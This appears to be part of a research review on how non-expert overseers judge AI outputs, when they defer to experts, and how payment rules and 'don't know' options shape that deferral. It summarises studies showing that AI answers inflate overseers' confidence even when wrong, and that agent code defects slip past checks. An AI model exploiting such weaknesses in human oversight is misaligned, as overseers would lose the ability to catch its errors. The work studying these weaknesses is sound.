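Shah and Zhou assume that a worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. Novices often violate this, because one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a batch. In an extreme case, a novice answers every question using a single rule of thumb about drug interactions and is 60% sure that it is sound. If it is, they will get all three gold questions right; if not, they will get all three wrong. Since 60% is below T = 0.75, they should skip everything and take 34 cents. But answering everything gives them a 60% chance of 80 cents, or 48 cents on average, so double or nothing rewards them for gambling on the shared assumption. The additive rule avoids this because each question adds its own p or T to the expected total, even when errors are correlated. Mixing subjects within a batch would reduce the problem.

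Attitudes to risk also move the threshold. A person who values money by its square root, so that 80 cents is worth only twice as much as 20, will answer a question under double or nothing only when p exceeds the square root of T. At T = 0.75 that is 0.87, so this person escalates too often. Shah and Zhou reply that each task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and that workers do tens or hundreds a day, so their hourly earnings soon settle near the average. They also show how to correct for a known attitude to risk. For the square-root worker, the payer would keep the 80-cent maximum but start the bonus at 14 cents instead of 34 and multiply it by 16/9 for each right answer. This works only if everyone on the job has the same attitude and the payer knows what it is. The reply about averages fails if someone can lose a promotion over one bad score, or if there is only one sitting,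 as in an examination.

A payment rule can get people to act on their beliefs, but it can't make those beliefs accurate. A novice who feels 95% sure of each of three gold answers, but has only a 60% chance of being right on each, expects 69 cents and gets 17 on average, half of what skipping would have paid. Novices might learn from such losses over many batches, though they can't tell from a zero which answer was wrong. When Shah and Zhou added random error (standard deviation 0.1) to workers' confidence in simulations, letting workers skip still improved the majority verdict about as much as it did without the error. But this is a mild test, because random error makes some workers too sure and others not sure enough. If novices were all overconfident in the same subject, the organisation would have to raise the value of a skip in that subject.

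Gold answers are also hard to get for difficult outputs, but nobody has to prepare them in advance. An organisation can wait until the novice has finished, then send three randomly chosen cases to an expert, as long as the novice can't predict which ones. Experts also make mistakes, however. If the expert is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no cases, independently of the novice, the novice's effective threshold changes from T to (T − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.05, a threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.89, and one of 0.95 becomes 1, so nobody has a reason to answer. The payer can compensate by lowering the value of a skip, in the first case from 0.85 to 0.815. There is no such correction for questions without a single right answer, such as whether a joke is in poor taste, and Shah and Zhou's theory excludes them.

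When no answer key exists, a payer can score novices against each other, a method known as peer prediction. If the payer simply rewarded agreement, two novices could earn full pay by approving everything. The score is therefore usually the rate at which they agree on the same case minus the rate at which they agree on different, randomly paired cases. Two novices who approve everything then score 1 − 1 = 0. If half of the AI's answers are right, and each novice judges 80% of them correctly and errs independently, they will agree on the same case 68% of the time and on different cases 50% of the time. Their score is 0.18, so honest work earns more than approving everything.

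It is hard to add a skip option to this scheme. In the same example, a novice with confidence p whose colleague is right with probability r expects to earn (2p − 1)(2r − 1)/2 from answering. If novices should skip when their confidence is below 0.75, and the colleague is right 80% of the time, a skip should pay 0.15. But if the colleague is right only 60% of the time, even a novice who is certain of the answer expects just 0.10 from answering, so everybody skips. The payer therefore has to know how reliable the novices are to set the value of a skip, which normally requires some gold questions.

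Peer scoring also rewards shared mistakes. When an AI's answer is wrong but convincing, most novices will approve it, and a novice who notices the error loses money by saying so. Random expert audits can offset this if they are worth enough points. Suppose agreement with a colleague is worth 1 point, the colleague is sure to approve, and an expert who makes no mistakes audits one case in ten. A novice who is 90% sure that the answer is wrong will score higher on average by rejecting it only if a correct verdict on an audited case earns more than 12.5 extra points.

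## Do non-experts know when an AI answer is beyond them?

Rewarding honest deferral can help only if novices are less confident when they are wrong. No payment would get a novice who is equally confident in every case to defer on the right ones. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the studies below that allow an estimate, the AUC is between about 0.6 and 0.75, so people have some idea of when they are wrong. But an AI's answer tends to raise their confidence whether or not the answer is right.

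### How an AI's answer changes confidence

The closest evidence comes from two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, in which people without specialist knowledge judged AI answers. In the conversation experiment, 192 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for their answer, discussed the question with a GPT-3.5 model, and then gave a new probability. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

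On their own, participants were right 55% of the time, or 60% on the questions where they said they weren't just guessing. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer the model had given before they talked to it.

A typical participant's confidence in the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave the answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 53% in both cases would end at about 84% on a right answer and 72% on a wrong one. The published confidence intervals imply that individual changes varied a lot, which makes that gap less useful. If the changes follow a bell curve, confidence rose more for a right answer than for a wrong one only about 63% of the time.

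Participants still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. So a novice can sometimes find a reason to doubt an AI by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

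Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall. The arguments kept confidence lower in both right and wrong answers, so people with an escalation button might have escalated more of both.

The research experiment gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 UK freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually right (75% were), and estimated the probability that it was correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a second estimate. After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence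 rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion.

This complicates any rule that novices should look into a case before escalating it. The earlier example of a novice who reads for ten minutes assumed that reading makes confidence more accurate. If reading mainly makes novices more confident, they will escalate fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones under such a rule.

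Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions didn't help: freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, against 74% for the others. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, and two of them (90% and 88%) beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. This is at most weak evidence, because the group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned to it.

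Money made little visible difference, but neither experiment tested the kind of payment described in the previous section. In the conversation experiment, half of the participants knew they would receive a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning strategy became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Knowing this had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence in the model's answer or calibration. In the research experiment, 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers after research. They joined later than the other 67 and had different instructions, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the money.

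### Keeping what you know and handing over the rest

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who discussed questions with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. There was no such pattern for reading-comprehension questions. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used.

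If they are right, people can tell which questions they can answer, which is what a "cannot judge" button requires. But accepting the AI's answer on all the other questions does not check the AI. As the published version of *Confirmation bias* points out, this strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable, because the overseer knows less and less that the model doesn't. A novice who recognises that a cardiology question is beyond them still has no reason to think the AI's answer is right, and has a good reason to call a cardiologist.

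Deciding whether to hand a case over also means comparing your own ability with that of whoever would receive it. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using classification tasks that either a person or an AI could do. The AI was more accurate than the people. Together they did better than the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to people, but not when people chose which cases to pass to the AI.

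In the 2019 working paper, Fügener and colleagues report that participants given a delegation strategy tried diligently to follow it but couldn't assess their own abilities correctly. Their poor delegation was therefore not due to dislike of the AI. This suggests that novices would follow a published deferral threshold, but that it would do little good if they misjudged which side of it they were on. The task is only analogous to escalation, because participants delegated cases to an AI and not to a human expert. The study also predates chatbots that generate arguments for their answers.

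A later study with GPT-4 found a similar shortfall, though it is not a replication, because participants received advice and always made the decision themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without that training to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI's advice was right on 80% of the items. When participants saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the others 74%, so both groups would have done better by always agreeing with it. On the items where the AI was wrong, the untrained group was wrong 76% of the time with its advice and 54% without it, compared with 66% and 52% for the tutors. The study didn't measure confidence, so we can't tell whether participants knew which cases they should have passed on.

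### Confidence in an AI agent's work

Overseers have more to check when an AI agent carries out a whole task. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants left the defect unfixed in 43 of the 71 such tasks with a usable result. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

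On average, participants were almost as confident when the defect remained as when they had fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks, 3.94 against 4.22 in the second). Between rounds, they saw how their earlier solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, but their confidence matched the results no better than before. The six beginners fixed 17% and the seven advanced programmers 57%, but less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

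These ratings probably understate how useful confidence could be for deciding when to defer. Participants kept working on a task until they were satisfied with the code, so anyone with doubts could act on them before giving a rating. Ratings taken halfway through might have distinguished good code from bad more clearly. Still, many people were satisfied for poor reasons. In 65 of the 71 tasks they made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but only 35 tasks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. Checking the wrong thing can leave an overseer satisfied with bad code, much as online research left the freelancers more confident in wrong answers.

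People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not spend more time or run more tests than others. An organisation could therefore ask novices how thoroughly they checked each case and send an expert the cases that a novice rates below their own average, though novices might stop answering candidly once they knew what the question was for.

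In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals (12 data science novices and eight experts) use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. By default, the agent makes up this information from some of the variables in the data, then uses the same variables to predict it, which produces a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more. Fifteen participants reached a trained model. Eleven of those models had this kind of flaw, and none of the seven novices and four experts who submitted them noticed.

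Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI were much more confident in the result (correlation 0.68), but their work was no better. An overseer's reported confidence in a case may therefore partly reflect a general attitude to AI, which doesn't help in choosing which cases to defer.

Ma and colleagues also asked people how involved they were when working with AI, and compared their answers with their involvement during the task. On a five-point scale, novices overstated their involvement by 1.08 points on average, while experts slightly understated theirs. Seven of the 12 novices overstated it and none understated it. However, participants were describing their usual work, and the task was unfamiliar to many of them. The gap is a reason to doubt novices' general accounts of how closely they supervise an AI, but it doesn't show whether they can tell which answers are beyond them.

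At least one novice knew that the work was beyond them. This designer rated both their confidence and their understanding at 1 out of 5, and said while reading the agent's output, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". They kept reading anyway, and the task included no one they could pass the work to.

### Does AI help weaken self-assessment?

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants typically thought they had solved about 17 but had solved about 13. A further experiment with 452 people gave similar results. People who knew more about AI were more confident, but less accurate in judging their own performance.

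People who overestimate their total score are poorly calibrated, but they may still be less sure of their wrong answers than their right ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured this ability, called discrimination, directly in an experiment with 704 people, using their confidence in each answer on a six-question test. The average AUC was 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for those who had used it without any extra support. Differences of this size between the study's five groups could easily arise by chance. On average, all five groups underestimated their scores, by between half a question and one question.

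Six questions give only a crude AUC for each person, and the calculation excluded anyone who got all six right or all six wrong, including 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI. Participants also rated their own test answers, not an AI's output. With those limits, the experiment is evidence against the idea that using AI destroys people's sense of what they know.

The danger may lie more in reading the AI's answer. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check, especially if they are novices. That would fit the jump in confidence among Recchia and colleagues' participants. An organisation could ask novices to rate their knowledge of a question's subject before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer can't inflate the rating, and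 then use the rating to decide who should judge the answer. The rating would still be a weak guide.

### Students who say when they would ask for help

Medical examinations give the best evidence that weak performers still have some insight into their own limits, although the students answer questions themselves rather than judge an AI's answers. Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017) analysed 6,600 answers from 330 fifth-year students in New Zealand in *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*. Each question included the option "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference". Students who chose another option rated their certainty on a scale describing whether they would need to consult someone in practice.

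| Certainty | What the student would do in practice | Share of all responses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ask someone or look it up before answering | 4% | – |
| Low | Give an answer, but need to consult | 26% | 46% |
| Moderate | Consult to confirm the answer | 43% | 58% |
| High | Not consult | 26% | 74% |

Students were right more often when they were more certain, but the differences were modest, with an AUC of about 0.61 for the pooled answers. Passing all the low-certainty answers (27.5% of the total) to an expert would have caught 36% of the errors, compared with 27.5% if the same number of answers had been chosen at random. Ada, the more perceptive novice in the earlier example, caught half of her errors by deferring on a fifth of her cases. Even for high-certainty answers, accuracy was well below the example threshold of 0.85. A panel of doctors was also more likely to consider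 a wrong answer unsafe when the student had been highly certain of it.

By their own certainty ratings, the students needed to consult someone on 74% of the questions, but they chose the "would ask someone" option on only 4%. That option earned no marks, so they had a reason to answer anyway. The ratings showed doubts that their use of the option alone would not have shown.

Among the 159 students who scored below the expected standard but not at the very bottom, accuracy rose with each level of certainty. For the 20 lowest scorers, Tweed and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any two levels, though a study could easily miss a real difference in a group that small.

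A larger study also raises doubts about how well the weakest students monitor themselves. Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020), in *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, followed 737 students through four tests of 150 questions each. They counted a student as monitoring themselves adequately on a test if the student's accuracy rose with certainty and their high-certainty answers were not significantly less accurate than the whole group's high-certainty answers, 84% of which were right. Students met both conditions in 87% of test results. Of the 532 students whose knowledge was up to standard on every test, 428 met both conditions every time, compared with only one of the 15 who were below standard on every test. Those 15 had studied medicine for at least a year and had no fluent AI answer in front of them, so a novice checking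 an AI's cardiology advice may have even less insight into what they know.

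## How do people use a "don't know" option when nothing rewards it?

The medical students who took Tweed and colleagues' certainty test had many doubts but seldom chose the option to ask someone, which earned no marks. Surveys show more clearly how people use such an option, because respondents usually get the same reward whatever they answer. Whether they say "don't know" depends on how the form presents it, how much effort they want to make and how bad they think it would be to make an error or admit ignorance. Survey respondents are only analogous to novices checking AI outputs, but there is much less evidence on people who do this.

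### "Unsure" in AI rating work

Until Google withdrew them in December 2024, its guidelines for Gemini's raters instructed those without critical expertise to "please skip this task", according to Android Authority. Google has not published how often raters skipped before the change, or how often they added the required note after it, so outsiders can't tell whether raters were skipping too much. Google DeepMind has also offered raters a "Can't confidently assess" option while discouraging its use.

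*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a data set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part of it, 123 Americans each rated 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". A separate question asked whether the topic was familiar, so raters could report not knowing the topic separately from being unsure of the verdict. The data set keeps each rater's answers to each conversation, so "Unsure" stays separate from "No", unlike in Civil Comments.

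The team removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The same-label rule screens out people who click without reading, but it would also screen out a novice who honestly answered "Unsure" every time.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, used a flag instead. Two professionals familiar with mobile apps independently labelled 200 of the agents' outputs and could also flag any of them as ambiguous. They labelled even the outputs they flagged, so the study kept their tentative verdicts. A third expert settled the uncertain cases. The description of the labelling reports how often the two professionals agreed but not how often they used the flag.

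Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had done such labelling. These teams had to decide, among other things, whether to ask labellers how certain they were, and published studies leave out many such decisions. The paper also distinguishes cases with unclear instructions from cases where the item contains too little information. A single "unsure" option would combine both with the cases that need an expert, although clearer instructions would solve the first kind and no rater can solve the second.

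### Permission to skip and a visible option

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone was told beforehand that they could skip any question, but only half saw an explicit "don't know" option. People without the option skipped 10 times out of 19,240, while people with it chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15% of the time.

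Respondents chose "don't know" more often on harder questions. Between 6% and 13% chose it on six of the issues, compared with 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax. People who knew little about politics used it about twice as often as the best informed. For AI rating, this suggests that guidelines allowing novices to skip will have very little effect unless the rating form also has a skip button.

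Asking people afterwards how sure they are doesn't fully replace a "don't know" option. On the estate tax, 79% of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it. But 38.5% chose "don't know" when they could, so some people who would have chosen it apparently claimed to be sure when the form left it out. An organisation that forces a choice and then collects confidence ratings may miss many of the cases that a "don't know" option would have caught.

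### What replaces a missing "don't know"

Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to answer at random when they had no "don't know" option, which would push results towards an even split. Averaged over all respondents and issues, leaving the option out moved results by only about one percentage point in that direction, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger among the 18% of respondents who knew least about politics. Without the option, their support for an infrastructure bill was 5.6 points lower, and their answers on abortion differed by 7.2 points. Three of the eight issues showed no such effect, and on the other five, the answers of the best-informed respondents barely changed.

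The largest shift was on the estate tax. Among the least informed, 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax when "don't know" was available, and almost half did when it wasn't. Random answers alone probably can't explain this increase, because if half of this group had no opinion and chose at random, the share would rise to only about 45%. The rest of the increase may be due to chance, or people without an opinion may have leaned towards keeping the law as it was.

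Guesses that lean in one direction do more harm than random ones. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, studied such guesses by asking people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, nine factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as where Barack Obama was born. Without a "don't know" option, people were 35 percentage points more likely to be right when the true answer suited their party. In a version that offered the option and discouraged guessing, the gap was 21 points. The share of right answers fell by about 17 points on questions whose true answer suited the respondent's party and stayed the same on the others.

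If "don't know" had mainly drawn people who knew the answer, correct answers should have become rarer on both kinds of question. The pattern better fits lucky guesses, with people who didn't know picking the answer that flattered their side and sometimes being right. However, the two versions also differed in other ways, including a request not to guess, so the whole effect can't be attributed to the option. In experiments reported by Bullock (2013), small payments for both correct and "don't know" answers also narrowed partisan gaps sharply.

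A novice who believes that the AI is usually right has a similar tendency. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 90% of them right, and novices judge 800 of them perfectly but don't understand the other 200. If the novices toss a coin on those 200, they approve about 820 answers in total, and the AI looks worse than it is. If they approve all 200, they approve 920 in total, so the AI looks better than it is and 20 wrong answers pass. In the experiments in the previous section, people became more confident even in wrong AI answers, which suggests that the second outcome is more likely.

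### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

People may also choose "don't know" when they know the answer or could work it out. In 2011, Luskin and Bullock tested this for political facts in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* by varying how strongly a survey encouraged or discouraged the response. They found little hidden knowledge. When the survey discouraged "don't know", respondents got 60.7% of questions right, but Shen and colleagues note that correcting for guesses reduces this to 47.1%, which implies that 22% of the right answers were lucky guesses.

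The correction for guessing treats wrong answers as evidence of guessing. If people who don't know the answer choose at random among four options, every three wrong answers imply about one lucky right one. The correction overstates guessing when people are wrong because they firmly believe something false, as often happens with a persuasive AI answer.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested for hidden knowledge more directly by asking people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were no better than chance. According to *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, which cites both this experiment and Luskin and Bullock's, roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know".

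That is 3% of the people who know the answer, but they can make up a larger share of those who say "don't know". If 600 of 1,000 people know a fact and 3% of them hide it, 18 people are hiding it. If 150 people say "don't know" in total, those 18 are 12% of them. An organisation whose novices are mostly competent should therefore expect more than 3% of its deferred cases to come from novices who know the answer.

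Mechanical Turk seems to be an exception. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They again found no evidence of hidden knowledge on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys, but found that people on Mechanical Turk did hide knowledge behind "don't know". They attribute this to workers having learned to avoid errors from attention checks and other quality controls.

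This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because people choose which platform to work on and may differ in other ways. Shen and colleagues' result also came from Mechanical Turk, and there the option mostly removed guesses. Still, paid AI raters are in a position more like Mechanical Turk workers than ordinary survey respondents, because they too face hidden tests and can lose work over errors. If Brown and Pope are right, an employer who checks raters strictly for mistakes may get too many deferrals even without paying for them.

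### "Don't know" as a way to save effort

Results are more worrying for questions of opinion. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) analysed experiments in face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. Offering a "no opinion" option reduced the number of opinions people gave without improving their quality. Less educated people and those who put little effort into the survey chose the option more often, and everyone chose it more for questions near the end. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that it encourages people to avoid the work of forming an opinion. Elkjær and Wlezien note that many survey organisations leave it out for this reason.

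The findings on facts and opinions conflict less than they seem to, because thinking harder rarely helps someone recall a name they never learned but can help them decide what they think about a policy. But effort does matter for some factual questions. In experiments with over 1,200 Americans, *What Citizens Know Depends on How You Ask Them* found that paying for correct answers or giving people more time raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%.

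Judging an AI's answer falls between the two. A novice may be unable to tell whether a drug dose is safe, but can often check whether the answer contradicts itself or whether the source it cites exists. If novices pressed a "cannot judge" button as soon as they saw an unfamiliar term, they would skip these checks. A form could put the checks first and offer the button only for the question that needs a specialist.

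### A citizen-science project without the option

Snapshot Serengeti, in which volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania, deliberately left out an "I don't know" button, though many volunteers asked for one. Margaret Kosmala, an ecologist on the project, explained on its blog that a good guess from a blurred flank or the tip of an ear still contains information. A volunteer who can't tell a wildebeest from a buffalo has at least ruled out the small and striped animals, and the project combines many people's guesses.

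Swanson and colleagues (2016) compared the volunteers' most common answer with experts' identifications for 3,829 images and found that the two agreed on 98% of them. Errors were more common for rare species. Disagreement among volunteers was a useful sign that an answer might be wrong, so the project could use it to choose images for expert review even when no volunteer admitted to being unsure.

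This worked with an average of 27 volunteers per image, although in simulations five were enough to classify 90% of images correctly. An organisation that collects only one or two verdicts on each AI output doesn't get the same protection. And if a fluent AI answer led most novices to make the same error, disagreement among them wouldn't reveal it.

### The social cost of asking for help

Escalation also has a drawback that survey respondents don't face, because somebody learns that the novice needed help. Kennedy and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, observed and interviewed medical trainees in teaching hospitals. Whether trainees asked a supervisor depended partly on how important the clinical question was and whether it lay within their competence. It also depended on whether the supervisor was approachable, and on the trainee's wish to appear independent and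 earn a good evaluation. Those who asked often phrased the request to protect their credibility, for example by showing how much they already knew.

People can still use help poorly when they ask a computer instead of another person. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, studied school students using a geometry program that offered hints. After repeated errors, students often kept trying answers when a hint would have helped. When they did ask, many clicked quickly through the explanations to the last hint, which nearly gave away the answer. The students were there to learn, so skipping the explanations defeated the purpose of the hints. Overseers, however, escalate to get an expert's answer, so their nearest equivalent to abusing hints is escalating a case without trying to judge it.

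Both studies concern learners rather than people judging AI outputs, but AI raters also have reason to worry about how their answers look. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement between labellers as a sign of error and refused to pay large numbers of them. The disagreement may instead have come from unclear instructions or items that were impossible to judge. If a manager scores raters by how often they match the majority, a guess is again safer than an honest "unsure".

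Fear of blame can therefore make novices escalate too little or too much. Trainees who think that asking for help makes them look weak escalate too little. Workers who have lost pay over mistakes may escalate cases they could have judged themselves. An organisation can't predict which will happen without knowing whether its novices think their managers dislike requests for help more than mistakes.

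### Telling the causes apart

Novices misuse a deferral option mainly because they don't realise a case is beyond them, because they want to save effort or because they fear blame. The table lists signs, inferred from the studies above, that might help an organisation recognise each cause.

| Cause | What the novice does | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Gives verdicts on cases they should defer | High confidence in wrong verdicts on gold questions, even after ample time and with a reward for being right |
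| Effort-saving | Defers, or picks any verdict, without trying | Very short times and more deferrals late in a batch; accuracy improves with pay or extra time |
| Fear of blame | Guesses if asking looks bad, or defers if mistakes look worse | Normal times; use of the button changes when managers change the penalties or stop seeing who pressed it |

Bergeron-Boutin and Chassé saw the first cause in a survey of 700 Americans, reported in *Do Citizens Know What They Don't Know?*. Those who knew least about politics remained fairly confident in their knowledge even after doing poorly on a test of it. The medical students, by contrast, knew they had doubts, so better self-knowledge would not have made them use the "don't know" option more.

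When novices defer too much, their best guesses can help show why. Suppose a novice defers on 150 yes-or-no cases and the organisation asks for a best guess on each. If the novice knows the answer to a share h of them and guesses at random on the rest, the share of correct guesses will be h + (1 − h)/2. A novice who gets 52% right knew the answer to about 4% of the cases and was right to defer. One who gets 80% right knew about 60% of them. If that novice spent eight seconds on a typical deferred case and a minute on the others, they were probably deferring to save effort. If the deferred cases took as long as the rest, fear of blame is more likely.

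The rate of deferral in a subject can also indicate how confident novices are in the verdicts they do give. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) found that, across 161 survey questions, the share of people answering "don't know" explained about half of the variation in the average confidence of those who gave an answer. An organisation that sees many deferrals on tax questions should therefore look more closely at the tax verdicts it did get from novices. A low rate is harder to interpret, because novices could either know the subject well or not realise what they are missing. Gold questions in that subject would show which explanation is right.

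## Does rewarding "don't know" make people defer when they should?

People often choose "don't know" when they are rewarded for it. It is less clear whether they choose it in the right cases, or whether the size of the reward matters as much as the theory of payment rules implies. Most of the evidence comes from picture labelling, political quizzes, examinations and urns of coloured balls, so it applies to AI oversight only by analogy. The exception is a group of experiments in which people judged arguments written by AI models and stated how sure they were.

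### Double or nothing on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested their double-or-nothing rule on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. They set nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs, naming dog breeds and transcribing audio clips. Each task had three versions, with 35 workers per version. In the ordinary version, workers could not skip questions and earned a fixed bonus for each gold question they answered correctly. The second version added an "I'm not sure" button and the double-or-nothing bonus. In the third, workers gave a level of confidence and were paid the matching bonus.

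In both new versions, workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. The total cost was similar to the ordinary version's, and usually a little lower. Slides from a talk on Shah and Zhou's work give figures for three of the tasks. The table's second column shows how sure a worker had to be for answering to pay more than skipping.

| Task | Confidence needed to answer | Share marked "I don't know" | Fall in error rate |
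|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the Golden Gate Bridge? | 67% | 20% | 75% |
| Which of ten breeds is this dog? | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| What does this blurred text say? | 33% | 25% | 50% |

Skipping may not account for the whole improvement. Suppose workers would have guessed on the bridge photographs they skipped and been right half the time. Leaving out those guesses, 20% of all answers, would cut the error rate by 75% only if the original rate was 12.5% or less. If it was higher, the workers in the new version must also have been more careful or more able.

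Workers paid under double or nothing had a reason to be careful, because their top bonus was higher. It was about 20 cents on the bridge task, compared with 15 cents in the ordinary version, and about $1 for dog breeds, compared with 56 cents. The instructions also advised them to mark "I'm not sure" when unsure. The button, the payment rule, the top bonus and the advice all changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them reduced the errors. In Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, displaying a "don't know" option led people to decline 15% of questions without any reward, so some of the skipping on Mechanical Turk would probably have happened under flat pay too.

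The results do ease the worry that abstention throws away weak evidence that could have improved a majority vote. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random and took the majority answer to each question. In most cases the majority was wrong less often when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more. Evidently, the guesses that skipping removed had hurt the vote more than they helped it. A skip option is less likely to help when novices all find the same wrong AI answer convincing, because they wouldn't use it.

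Shah and Zhou call these experiments preliminary. They argue that workers who see a payment rule for a few minutes, with at most a few dollars at stake, can't be expected to understand it fully, and that moderate changes to the amounts would probably have made little difference. If so, the workers were responding to the general idea that wrong answers are costly and skips are safe, rather than to a particular threshold. The thresholds for answering were also low. Workers needed to be only one-third sure in five of the tasks, half sure in three and two-thirds sure in one, compared with 0.85 in the earlier example of an overseer with an expert on call. None of the workers who sent comments complained about the rule, even though one wrong answer to a gold question wiped out the bonus.

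### What it means to accept a small sure payment

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered people much less for admitting ignorance. In their second experiment, Mechanical Turk users answered questions such as how far unemployment had changed under George W. Bush. They had 20 seconds to place a marker on a scale. The marker covered a fifth of the scale, and an answer counted as correct if the marker overlapped the true figure.

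One group received a flat 50 cents for seven questions. A second group earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, with the amount set at random. A third group earned the same for correct answers but could also choose "don't know", which paid 20%, 25% or 33% as much. The third group chose "don't know" 48% of the time.

When "don't know" paid 20% as much as a correct answer, people chose it 46% of the time, which is remarkably often for so small a reward. Suppose a correct answer pays 50 cents and "don't know" pays 10 cents. Someone with no idea of the answer has about a one-in-five chance of being right wherever they put the marker on the scale, so a guess is also worth about 10 cents on average. Someone who can rule out even one-fifth of the scale has about a one-in-four chance if they guess within the rest. Their guess is worth about 12.5 cents, so they should guess. Bullock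 and colleagues infer that the people who chose "don't know" thought one position on the scale about as likely to be right as any other.

Some people may have chosen "don't know" because they dislike gambling, even for small sums. The person in the earlier example who values money by its square root would take the 10 cents unless they were more than 45% sure of their answer. The time limit may also have made "don't know" attractive as the quickest response. Even so, people who choose it show the organisation that they have little confidence in any answer, which is the purpose of a deferral option.

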